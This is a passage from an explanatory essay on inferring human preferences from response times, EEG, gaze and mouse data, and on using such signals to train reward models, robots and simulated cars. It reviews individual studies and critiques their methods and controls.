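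The Boltzmann model rules this out by fixing the shape of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the known result that, without an assumption of that kind, choice frequencies reveal no preference at all. In its example, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's appetite for risk varies, and they take the certain 1 on 60 per cent of occasions. The lottery still has the higher average utility, by 0.05, because it is worth up to 2.3 more than the certain 1 when the person is willing to take risks and at most 0.83 less when they are cautious.

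That average depends on the units of utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the certain 1 a utility of 1 on every occasion. If winning 20 has a utility of 1 on every occasion instead, the person makes the same choices, but the average now favours the certain option by about 0.05. An observer therefore needs some way to compare the strength of the person's wishes on different days, which choices alone do not provide.

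### What response times add

*Time Will Tell* adds the assumption that people decide faster when the difference in value between the options at that moment is larger. There is good evidence for this. People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart, and experiments on favourite colours and on gambles found the same effect. The observer only needs to know that larger differences never slow people down, not how much faster people get.

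Under this assumption, each time limit t corresponds to a size of difference c. The woman takes the cup within t seconds exactly when v is at least c, and the bottle within t seconds exactly when v is at most −c. Suppose her record looks like this:

| Decisions made within | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 10 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 25 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 |

If the cup is ahead at every possible time limit, then for every c ≥ 0

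P(v ≥ c) ≥ P(v ≤ −c).

The average of v equals the left side minus the right side, summed over all c, so it can't be negative. The observer can therefore conclude, without knowing the shape of the noise, that she prefers the cup on average. If her first-second decisions had been 5 cups and 15 bottles, the test would have failed, because she might care most on the rarer mornings when she chooses the bottle.

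The test includes the case with no time limit, so it can never favour the option that the person chose less often. In the lottery example, the fastest decisions are all for the lottery but most decisions are for the certain 1, so the test is inconclusive. This avoids a wrong answer but doesn't identify the preferred option. However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test recovers every preference when the noise is symmetric.

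If the noise is symmetric, we can also draw conclusions about pairs the person has never faced. Suppose the woman chooses a jug over the cup 80 per cent of the time and over the bottle 75 per cent of the time. For each pair, let p be the jug's share and m the average difference in its favour. Because the noise is symmetric, v exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which is a fraction 1 − p of the time. The fastest (1 − p)/p of her jug choices are therefore those with v above 2m. The slowest of these takes as long as a choice in which the difference is exactly 2m.

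The observer looks at the fastest quarter of her choices of the jug over the cup, and the fastest third of her choices of the jug over the bottle. If the cut-off times are 1.5 and 1.2 seconds respectively, the jug's advantage over the cup is smaller than its advantage over the bottle, so she prefers the cup to the bottle. Her choice percentages alone would have suggested the opposite. If the noise also has the same distribution around the average for every pair, the observer can use the response times to predict how often she would choose the cup over the bottle.

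A response time shows the size of v but not its sign, much like an unsigned prediction error. We infer the sign from her choice by assuming that she takes what she values more at that moment. A woman who always took what she valued less would have the same response times, so they cannot rule out the anti-competent explanation. Using response times replaces an assumption about noise with one about speed, which is easier to test.

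### Response times in AI training

Most AI work on response times assumes the *drift-diffusion model*. A person accumulates noisy evidence for the two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them. If v is the difference in value and a is the threshold, which reflects how cautious the person is, then

P(cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) and E[T] = (a/v) tanh(av).

T is the decision time, which excludes the time needed to take in the options. The choice probabilities match the Boltzmann model, with 2a in place of β. If choosing the cup counts as +1 and choosing the bottle as −1, the average choice is tanh(av), and dividing it by the average decision time gives v/a.

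Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base their method on this ratio in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. The ratio is most useful when preferences are strong, which is when choices are least informative. If the woman takes the cup 999 times in 1,000 and a = 1, her average decision time is 0.29 in the model's units. If her preference were twice as strong, it would be about 0.14. A hundred decisions would give a standard error of about 0.016, so an observer could easily tell the two cases apart.

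Response times can also separate caution from strength of preference. Li and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one based on the formula

v² = ½ × (average choice / average decision time) × log-odds of the choice.

Suppose the woman takes the cup 88 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are 2 and the average choice is 0.76. If her average decision time is also 0.76, then v = 1. If she takes four times as long, v = 0.5 and a = 2, so she is twice as cautious and her preference is half as strong. A robot could use this to compare her preference with her husband's when it doesn't know how carefully each of them chooses. The formula measures value relative to the noise in a person's evidence, so the comparison assumes the noise is the same for both.

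Li and colleagues tested their method with three datasets of human choices and response times, and found that it identified the best option more reliably than a method using choices alone. For the test, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated new answers from it, so they assumed that the model was correct.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. It proves that for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner has only choices, but much more slowly when it also has response times. The largest test used a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images. An existing scoring program supplied the preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times.

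Real response times may also reflect things other than preference, such as long texts or an interruption. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and compares them only within groups such as one annotator's answers. If an annotator decided between A and B faster than between C and D, the method learns a stronger preference between A and B. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match a method based on choices alone. The response times were also simulated, and the language-model experiments used agreement between annotators instead. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) relaxes the assumptions in another way, with estimators that also work for other models of how people decide.

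Some of the latest work deals with groups of people who disagree. Suppose six annotators prefer answer A with v = 1 and four prefer answer B with v = 2. With a = 1, they choose A 54 per cent of the time, although B has the higher average value. Dividing the average choice by the average response time still favours A, because the result has the same sign as the average choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average value even when nobody knows which annotator gave which answer.

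*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses a different goal, a model that adapts to each new person from a few examples. It proves that choices alone can't make this work for every possible person, but that response times remove the obstacle if people follow the drift-diffusion model and several annotators share each reward function.

### Brain activity recorded without a choice

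Response times can predict choices between options that a person has never compared. This makes them useful even by the standard of Gul and Pesendorfer, who objected that economists need only choices.

Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel made a similar case for brain data in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, to scan people who were looking at snack foods without choosing between them. The same people later made choices, which the researchers used to fit a model linking choices to the earlier scans. The model could predict choices involving new foods or new people. This would be useful when there are no choices to observe, for example because a product isn't on sale yet. But the researchers trained and tested the model on choices, so its success doesn't show that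 the brain contains a preference that choices would contradict.

People sometimes have a reason to hide what they want. When a group shares the cost of something that benefits everyone, each member can save money by claiming not to value it. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (2009), Krajbich, Camerer, Ledyard and Rangel told participants how much a shared good was worth to them, trained a classifier to infer this value from fMRI, and based each person's payment on both the value they reported and the classifier's estimate.

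Even a poor classifier can make honesty earn more than lying. Suppose it distinguishes a high value from a low one 60 per cent of the time, and a participant gains $2 if the report matches the reading and loses $3 if it doesn't. An honest participant expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = $0, while a liar expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −$1. The participant's own report provides most of the information, and the scan only makes lying expensive. Honest people still lose $3 four times in ten, which they might find hard to accept outside a laboratory.

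The classifier's labels were unusually reliable because the experimenters had assigned the values themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a scan can detect a value someone has just been given, which may be easier than detecting how much they already like cups.

### EEG and language models

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, asked whether EEG could replace the preference labels that developers use to train language models. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people who read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and tried to work out whether each was positive, negative or neutral.

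The researchers paired the sentences and trained a decoder to use both the text and the EEG to give the more positive sentence a higher score. It was right 82.9 per cent of the time with text and EEG, 79.3 per cent with text alone, and 75.4 per cent when random noise replaced the EEG. They then used the decoder's judgements to train GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive reviews. This worked about as well as training on human ratings, although the comparison used only 506 pairs built from 47 sentences.

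The labels came from an existing set of sentences that other people had rated for sentiment. Nobody asked the 12 readers which sentences they preferred. A reader can recognise a positive review of a film she hated, and if her EEG showed her dislike, the training would treat it as noise. The experiment therefore shows that EEG adds a little information about a sentence's sentiment, but not that it reveals the reader's preferences.

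*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to measuring preferences. Twenty-one people compared pairs of answers from AI models that work with both images and text, while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings contained some information about preferences, and they matched human labels better than AI-generated labels. But adding EEG to existing *reward models*, programs that predict how much people will like an answer, did not improve their performance.

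Real EEG did better than noise in both studies, but this is a weak test because noise can make a decoder worse, as it did for Harada and Oseki. A developer who already has the text needs to know whether adding EEG improves on a good prediction from the text alone. *Cognitive Feedback* found an improvement of 3.6 percentage points, and *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* found none.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used participants' own ratings as labels. Ten people looked at computer-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers correctly about 81 per cent of the time, using two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. The researchers asked for each rating twice and dropped the trials in which the two answers differed. This made the labels more reliable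 but also removed the cases in which people were unsure, where another source of information would have been most useful.

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to improve images. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and an image generator made a new image. With one generator, GPT-4o Image, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 per cent. The baseline was the first image, so some or all of the improvement may have come from rewriting the prompt. To measure what the EEG contributed, the researchers would also need to test rewriting the prompts equally often without it.

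### Gaze and mouse movements

Eye movements are easier to record than EEG, and some researchers have used them to train reward models. Harada and Oseki describe a reward model by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues that used artificial gaze data, which a program generated from the text. Such data may help a reward model by showing which words people usually look at, but they can't show what a particular reader thinks, because the program generated them without any measurements of that reader.

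In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected webcam gaze data and mouse movements from 59 online workers, who asked AI models questions about topics they had chosen. In the main experiment, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. A reward model based on the text alone predicted their preference correctly about 55 per cent of the time. A model that also used gaze and mouse movements reached 64 per cent, mostly because people spent longer on the answers they liked and read further into them.

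That figure is probably too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the parts they later used for testing. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61 per cent. Some of the measurements also covered the time when people were entering their answers, so the mouse data may partly have reflected those answers.

The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training:

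| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of the predictions | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| The users' own labels | – | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and text | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and text | 61% | 0.11 |
| Gaze, mouse and text | 64% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to mouse data made the predictions slightly more accurate but the trained models worse. Chang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had fitted noise in the gaze data. Predictions based on mouse movements also produced better models than the labels they were meant to predict. This may be partly because the training gave more weight to confident predictions but couldn't do the same for the users' labels, which had no measure of confidence. An AI model scored the trained models on general quality, so a higher score doesn't show that the predictions captured what these particular users wanted.

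### Can a decoder know more than its labels?

A decoder can be more accurate than the labels that trained it if the errors in the labels are random. Suppose the woman rates each of the robot's moves but presses the wrong button 20 per cent of the time, whatever her EEG looks like. Let q be the probability that she approves of a move, given her EEG y. A well-trained decoder learns

P(label "approve" | y) = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

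This is above one half exactly when q is, so the wrong presses don't change the decoder's classification. If her EEG separated approval from disapproval perfectly, the decoder would always be right about whether she approved, even though it would agree with her button presses only 80 per cent of the time.

A decoder can also supply judgements where there are no labels, which is the main attraction for developers who want more data. When the labels are only yes or no, its confidence may indicate how strong a preference is. But an unusual preference or a loose electrode can lower that confidence, so someone would have to check it against a separate measure of preference strength.

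More recordings don't correct systematic errors in the labels. If the woman's husband bought the bottle and so she always says she likes it, the decoder learns to read any signs of disappointment in her EEG as approval. Training it on more recordings with the same labels would make it better at predicting what she says.

To find out whether the EEG shows more than her ratings, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on those ratings, such as which drink she takes when nobody is watching. They could train the decoder on ratings she gave in private, then look at the cases where its predictions differ from her polite answers. If her private choices matched the predictions in those cases, the signal would have revealed something her answers had hidden. None of the EEG and gaze experiments described here included such a test.

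## What happened when brain signals were used to correct or train robots and other agents?

A robot can use a decoder's output to correct its current move, or as a reward to learn from over many moves. Researchers have tried both, with robot arms, computer games and simulated cars.

These experiments show less about reading goals when the experimenters told participants what the robot should do, because the EEG can then only show whether people noticed it doing something else. It also matters whether anyone watched the robot as it learned, since some researchers replay old recordings or simulate the signal. A robot that learns faster with EEG may be benefiting from something other than the person's reactions. Researchers can check by repeating the experiment with *mismatched EEG*, which was recorded at a different moment or from a different person. If the robot learns just as well, the reactions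 were not what helped it.

### Early experiments

In *Robot reinforcement learning using EEG-based reward signals* (2010), Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez proposed deriving a robot's reward from the brain activity of someone watching it. They could distinguish different levels of error on single trials, and a learning algorithm then used the decoded rewards to learn new tasks similar to the first.

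*Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) tested EEG-based correction on a real robot. A person watched the robot reach for one of two objects, and if the system detected an error-related potential (ErrP), the robot switched to the other. When the system misread the EEG, the robot's wrong response could set off a second ErrP in the person. Decoding improved greatly when the system used this second signal too.

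The second signal helps because it is more evidence of what the woman wants. Suppose the arm starts towards the bottle, the robot considers the bottle and the cup equally likely to be her goal, and each reading is right 70 per cent of the time. An error reading raises the probability that she wants the cup from 50 to 70 per cent, so the arm switches to the cup. If the next reading shows no error, the probability rises to 84 per cent. If it shows another error, the probability returns to 50 per cent.

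*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to train agents in three navigation games. A decoder trained on EEG from people watching one game also worked for the others, and the feedback helped the agents learn faster.

These experiments showed that robots and game agents can use ErrPs. They are weaker evidence that ErrPs can reveal a person's goal, because the researchers had already decided which object was correct and what counted as success in the games.

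### Learning a preferred route

In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm had to learn how each user wanted it to pass an obstacle, since some people are more daring than others. The arm could already pick up objects, put them down and steer round obstacles. Thirteen able-bodied people took part, although the researchers designed the method for people who cannot use their arms.

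An ErrP shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. If the woman's EEG shows an error as the arm passes a row of glasses, the arm may be too close to them or needlessly far away. Batzianoulis and colleagues therefore combined the decoder with inverse reinforcement learning. The robot tries different routes, the decoder checks her EEG for ErrPs on each one, and the robot infers a reward function that explains the results. It uses a Gaussian process, a method for estimating a smooth function from a few noisy points. Because the function is smooth, a bad reaction to a gap of 5 centimetres also lowers the estimated reward for a gap of 6.

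To see how quickly this can work, suppose the woman prefers a gap of 5, 10 or 20 centimetres, and the robot considers all three equally likely. The decoder flags 75 per cent of the passes she dislikes and 25 per cent of those she likes. The robot tries each gap once, and the decoder flags the passes at 5 and 20 centimetres but not the one at 10. The probability that she prefers 10 centimetres is then

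0.75³ / (0.75³ + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25²), or about 82 per cent.

In the experiment, the robot adapted to people's preferences with fewer than five demonstrations, which did not have to be optimal. This is the clearest case so far of a brain signal helping a robot learn something that might vary between people. But the robot needed so few demonstrations because it only had to learn how people wanted it to avoid obstacles, not the task itself.

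Even a correct answer leaves some of the ambiguity that earlier sections described. A woman may want a wide gap because she is afraid the robot will break the glasses, or because its arm startles her. If someone replaces the glasses with plastic cups, the robot can pass close by in the first case but should still keep its distance in the second. To tell which reason applies, it would have to see her reactions both with the glasses and with the cups.

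### Training a robot on old recordings

An ErrP decoder usually outputs a probability, and a robot that reduces this to "error" or "no error" loses information. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) instead gave the robot a reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an error. An uncertain reading of 0.55 therefore lowers the reward much less than a confident one of 0.95.

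The researchers trained a simulated arm to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and a piece of bread. One version received only a *sparse reward*, for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. Another received a *dense reward*, which also scored how closely the arm's path followed an ideal one. A third received the sparse reward plus a reward decoded from EEG recordings. The recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained the decoder on the other eleven people's recordings, and its accuracy was typically between 70 and 90 per cent.

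In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of test runs with the EEG reward, 54 per cent with the dense reward and none with the sparse reward alone. Its route was less direct with the EEG reward than with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the aim of following the user's implicit preferences rather than taking the shortest path. But the EEG came from 12 people reacting to another robot in an earlier experiment, so it could not reflect any opinion about how near this arm came to the cereal box.

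The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched recordings to the simulated arm's moves, and the meaning of the result depends on this. They may have played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong. In that case, the rule for deciding what was wrong supplied the goal, and the EEG supplied only realistic noise. Or they may have played the recordings in their original order, whatever the arm was doing. Write zₜ for the EEG reward at step t, z̄ for its average and w for its weight. If zₜ has nothing to do with the arm's behaviour, then

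E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + wzₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] + wz̄ Σ γᵗ.

With a fixed number of steps, the last term is the same for every policy, so the EEG reward cannot change which policy is best. It could still affect learning, because an arm that almost never receives the sparse reward has little to learn from, and random rewards might make it explore more widely. Training the arm on mismatched EEG would test this, but Kim and colleagues report no such control.

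A follow-up from the same group, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, leaves the same doubt. It describes the recordings as "streamed sequentially", which suggests that they played in order, but also calls the resulting judgements "temporally aligned". The researchers used the same dataset and a similar task, trained for 250,000 steps instead of 150,000, and changed the EEG reward to 0.5 − p, so that an uncertain reading would count for nothing. They then varied its weight:

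| Weight of the EEG reward | Success rate | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

With EEG weights up to 0.3, the arm succeeded more often than without EEG. At 0.1 and 0.2 it also collided more often than without EEG, although the paper concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions. Success rates varied greatly between runs, with a spread of about 0.4 around most of these averages, so the differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance.

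At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise in the EEG reward made the arm overcautious, and suggest that such caution might be useful where safety matters most. In the first study, the highest weight tested (0.7) gave the best results. The two studies used different formulas for the EEG reward, so their weights are not directly comparable, and developers can't yet take a good weight from the literature.

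### Predicting a driver's brain response

A robot that learns directly from EEG needs someone wearing an EEG cap throughout its training. An ErrP also comes too late to prevent the mistake that caused it, a serious drawback in a car. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, tried to solve both problems by training a neural network to predict a driver's brain response from the view of the road.

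Of the 32 people recruited to drive in a virtual-reality simulator, 12 were excluded because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the task. In the main scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning. About 300 to 500 milliseconds later, their EEG showed a P300, the large wave that follows rare or important events. It was much larger when they had to brake themselves than when software controlled the pedals.

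The researchers labelled each response high or low, using a cut-off of 1.7 microvolts that split the training examples in half. Their network predicted the label from a series of simplified images of the scene and was right 82 per cent of the time. They then trained a simulated car with a reward for keeping a good distance and three penalties: the predicted probability of a high response, 100 for a collision, and 1 for standing still.

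In the braking scenario, the car trained with the EEG-based penalty scored 79 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines distance covered and collisions. The same learning algorithm without the penalty scored 16, and a version that started by imitating human drivers scored 55. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a reward model on explicit feedback from three people, who spent about ten hours making 2,000 comparisons between pairs of short clips. The car trained on their answers scored 66. In a second scenario, where the car had to turn left across traffic, the EEG-based method scored 57 and explicit feedback scored 49.

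The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in the braking scenario is large, but the advantage over explicit feedback is much less certain, because the researchers trained only five cars with each method and the scores varied widely. If the reported spreads of 31 and 39 points describe the variation between those cars, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 22 points.

The bridge assumption here is also unusual. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the size of a P300, which doesn't show disapproval, as a sign of how much mental effort a situation demands. Their method assumes that a car should avoid demanding situations. This is reasonable when the demanding event is a car braking ahead. But a driver's brain may also respond strongly to a gap opening in heavy traffic, and a car trained on that response would learn to avoid gaps.

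The car also did not have to learn what drivers wanted, because the researchers had told participants to reach their destination as fast as possible without colliding, and had built the penalty for collisions into the reward. The EEG may have helped by providing a warning before a collision, when the other rewards did not yet reflect the danger. Such a warning might not need EEG, since the network may have learned to recognise scenes in which the car ahead is very close, and a programmer could write a penalty for that directly. The researchers could test what the brain data contributed by training a second network on shuffled EEG labels and a third on a simple measure of danger, but their main comparisons include neither.

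### Wrong goal or wrong method?

In the route experiment, the robot had to try several paths to find out what was wrong with the first. The robot could learn faster if the brain signal showed what kind of mistake it had made.

Santaniello and colleagues' headband recordings of blood flow provide a test of this, because their simulated robot arm failed in two ways. In "suboptimal" trials it moved smoothly to the wrong place. In "worst-case" trials it kept the right goal but moved abruptly, and sometimes dropped or threw the block. When participants were only watching, a classifier that had to tell good performance and the two kinds of failure apart reached an F1 score of 0.50, where chance is 0.33. On people it had not been trained on, it scored 0.33. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised this to 0.41.

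The classifier may have detected people's reactions to sudden movement rather than their judgements about goals and methods, because a robot that throws a block looks very different from one that moves smoothly. The way the researchers divided the data may also have inflated the results. They cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows overlapped. A five-minute recording contains only about 50 six-second windows that don't overlap. If overlapping windows went into both the training data and the test data, the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising moments it had already seen. That would help explain why classifiers trained on a single person scored 0.75 on that person's data but failed on everyone else's, although differences between people's brains could have the same effect. Santaniello and colleagues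 present the work as a first step, and they did not use the signal to train an agent.

A newer system, *Neural Value Alignment*, is built around the difference between a wrong goal and a wrong method. Xin Xu, Sang Wan Lee and colleagues developed it with Microsoft Research Asia in a collaboration that began in June 2023. In 2024, Xu and Lee presented a conference paper on decoding people's prediction errors. The full study, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026, and KAIST, a South Korean university, announced the system the following month.

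As in the kitchen example, one action can serve several goals, and one goal can lead to several actions. In KAIST's announcement, the researchers try to resolve this ambiguity with two brain responses. A *reward prediction error* appears when the AI has misunderstood what the person ultimately wants, so when the system decodes one, it looks for a different goal. A *state prediction error* appears when the AI has the right goal but pursues it in an unexpected way, so the system keeps the goal and changes its method.

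The researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI perform tasks. They report that the two kinds of mistake produced different patterns, that a third pattern appeared when both occurred together, and that a deep-learning decoder could identify from the EEG how the person was interpreting the AI's behaviour. The announcement doesn't state the number of participants, describe the tasks or report the decoder's accuracy.

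The evidence that an AI can use these signals to adapt comes from simulations. The method adapted faster than existing ones when the simulated person's goal suddenly changed or when some of the feedback was missing. It also did better than versions that used only one of the two signals, or only behaviour. Because the programmers decided what the simulated person wanted and how her signals depended on it, these results show only that such signals would be useful if they worked as assumed. They don't show how well an AI would adapt to a real person's EEG.

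Decoders that distinguish a wrong goal from a strange route could be very useful. Suppose the arm approaches the cup by a strange route, and an ordinary ErrP decoder flags 70 per cent of strange approaches whether or not the object is the right one. The robot then learns nothing from a flag about which object the woman wants. If a better decoder outputs "wrong goal" after 60 per cent of approaches to the wrong object and 15 per cent of strange approaches to the right one, a "wrong goal" output after the same move raises the probability that she wants the bottle from 50 to 80 per cent.

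### Would the separation survive outside the laboratory?

The two prediction errors have standard definitions in learning theory, and these do not line up neatly with goals and methods. The reward prediction error is the signed prediction error δ described earlier. A common definition of the state prediction error is

1 − P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the probability that the person gave to what then happened. It measures surprise and has no sign. For a woman who wants the cup and expects the arm to take its usual route to it, the definitions give these results:

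| What the arm does | Reward prediction error | State prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an unexpected route that she doesn't mind | About zero | Large |
| Takes an unexpected route over the glasses, which worries her | Negative | Large |
| Takes an unexpected shortcut, which pleases her | Positive | Large |
| Goes for the bottle | Negative | Large |

A bad route to the right object and a move towards the wrong object produce the same combination. A robot that follows the rule in KAIST's announcement may therefore respond to her worry about the glasses by giving up on the cup. With the shortcut, a robot that treats every state prediction error as a sign of a wrong method would abandon a route she likes. The real decoder might avoid these mistakes by using the size of the responses or other details of the EEG, but the researchers would have to test it on methods that people dislike and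 methods that pleasantly surprise them.

In the simplest version of the kitchen example, the state prediction error measures surprise and always equals the absolute value of the reward prediction error. Suppose the cup is worth 1 to her and the bottle 0, there is only one route to each, and she expects the bottle with probability p. If the bottle comes, the state prediction error is 1 − p and the reward prediction error is −(1 − p). If the cup comes, both are p. The two errors can differ in size only if some events are surprising without being much better or worse than expected.

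Calibration is also difficult because researchers must already know what each participant wants, and the easiest way to know is to assign the goal. KAIST's announcement doesn't say whether the team assigned goals.

At home, nobody assigns goals, and whether a robot has the wrong goal or only the wrong method depends on what the person wants. If the woman is thirsty, bringing the bottle instead of the cup is a different way of getting her a drink, but if she wants the cup to measure flour, the robot has mistaken her goal. Her brain could still respond differently in the two cases, since the first would surprise her and the second would also disappoint her. A decoder trained in the laboratory might therefore still work, but it would be distinguishing surprise from disappointment, and the robot would need other information to work out what had disappointed her.

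Assigned goals may also produce weaker disappointment than real ones. A participant told to want the cup loses little if the robot picks up the bottle. Researchers could test this by letting participants choose their own goal, write it down and seal it in an envelope before the robot moves. They would decode the EEG before opening the envelope, then compare the result with what the participant wrote. The robot should sometimes take an annoying route to the right object, so that the decoder can't succeed just by detecting annoyance.

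Even a perfect "wrong goal" signal only rules out the goal the robot is pursuing. That is enough to identify the right goal when the only options are a cup and a bottle, but with ten drinks on the counter, nine remain, and a robot that tries them one at a time will need five or six attempts on average.

### Controls with mismatched EEG

None of the recent studies in this table reports training an agent on mismatched EEG:

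| Study | Who set the goal? | Where did the signal come from? | Control with mismatched EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues and their follow-up | The researchers | Recordings of people watching another robot | None reported |
| Zhuang and colleagues | The researchers | A network's predictions, based on earlier EEG | None in the main comparisons |
| Santaniello and colleagues | The researchers | New recordings, but no agent learned from them | None reported |
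| Neural Value Alignment (KAIST) | Not stated | New EEG for the decoder, simulation for the adaptation | None mentioned in the announcement |

A proper test in the kitchen would need three copies of the same robot. The first would learn from the woman's live EEG readings, the second from her readings from another session, and the third without EEG. The second robot would receive about as many "error" labels as the first, but they would be attached to arbitrary moves. If it learned as well as the first, her reactions would have contributed nothing.

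Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a similar comparison for prediction. They used three public datasets of people working with or watching robots, and tested only on people whose data was not used for training. The scores below are the percentage chance that a predictor ranks a random example of one class (such as an error) above a random example of the other (such as a correct move). Guessing would score 50.

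| What the predictor had to detect | Without EEG | EEG alone | Both | Both, with mismatched EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a robot selected the wrong target (16 people) | 71.8 | 77.4 | 83.0 | 67.0 |
| Whether a robot's action led to an error (12 people) | 49.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 50.2 |
| Whether the human or the robot would act next (11 people) | 85.9 | 61.4 | 86.7 | 84.4 |

For the two kinds of robot error, the advantage from EEG disappeared when the EEG was mismatched. This is good evidence that EEG contains information about what people have just seen. For predicting who would act next, EEG improved an already good predictor by less than one point, and the difference was not statistically significant.

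The second dataset may be the one that Kim and colleagues replayed, since both come from 12 people watching a robot. If so, those recordings differ between errors and correct actions, but a simulated arm can benefit from this only if the simulation replays an error recording when the arm itself makes an error.

Comparing correct EEG with mismatched EEG can exaggerate what EEG contributes, as can the comparison with random noise in Harada and Oseki's experiment. In the first dataset, scores are 16 points higher with the correct EEG than with mismatched EEG, but only 11 points higher than with no EEG.

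Yu and colleagues measured both differences for each case. Let y be 1 if the robot made an error and 0 if it did not, and let the loss of a prediction p be (p − y)². Suppose the robot made an error, and the predictor gave this a probability of 0.6 without EEG, 0.8 with the correct EEG, and 0.5 on average with mismatched EEG, with little variation. The losses are 0.16, 0.04 and about 0.25. The correct EEG therefore lowers the loss by 0.12 compared with no EEG (the *system gain*) and by about 0.21 compared with mismatched EEG (the *matching gain*).

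In the two error datasets, both gains were positive in about two-thirds of cases, and neither was positive in about a fifth. EEG can therefore improve predictions on average while making many individual ones worse. Yu and colleagues trained a program to estimate in advance when EEG would help, based on the predictions with and without it, their confidence and the quality of the signal. By using EEG in only the most promising 40 per cent of cases, they kept 69 per cent of the average improvement in the first dataset and 87 per cent in the second. A kitchen robot could use a similar program to ignore the cap when the reading is poor and the camera already gives a clear answer.

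A mismatch control shows whether the readings belong to the events, but not whether they reveal a goal. If an experimenter told the woman to want the cup, the correct EEG should perform better than mismatched EEG simply because she notices the arm going the wrong way.

Yu and colleagues also applied their program to three further datasets. In one, researchers had recorded EEG, eye movements and hand movements as people prepared to hand objects to a robot. The program used the EEG in only 2 per cent of cases, and accuracy did not change. Yu and colleagues suggest that people's visible behaviour may already have shown what they were about to do. EEG and other body signals were more useful in another dataset, on the mental effort of switching between tasks. There, the program used the prediction that included EEG in 19 per cent of cases, and accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points.

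## Would brain and body signals make good oversight data?

EEG clearly improved Yu and colleagues' predictions when people watched a robot make a visible mistake. Some researchers hope to use such signals to train AI systems of every kind.

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, coined the term *passive brain-computer interface* for a device that decodes a person's mental state without surgery or any effort from the person. In *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, a Foresight Institute podcast episode, Zander argues that continuous neural feedback could improve AI training dramatically compared with human ratings, and thinks it may be the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Zander co-founded Zander Labs, a company in this field, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

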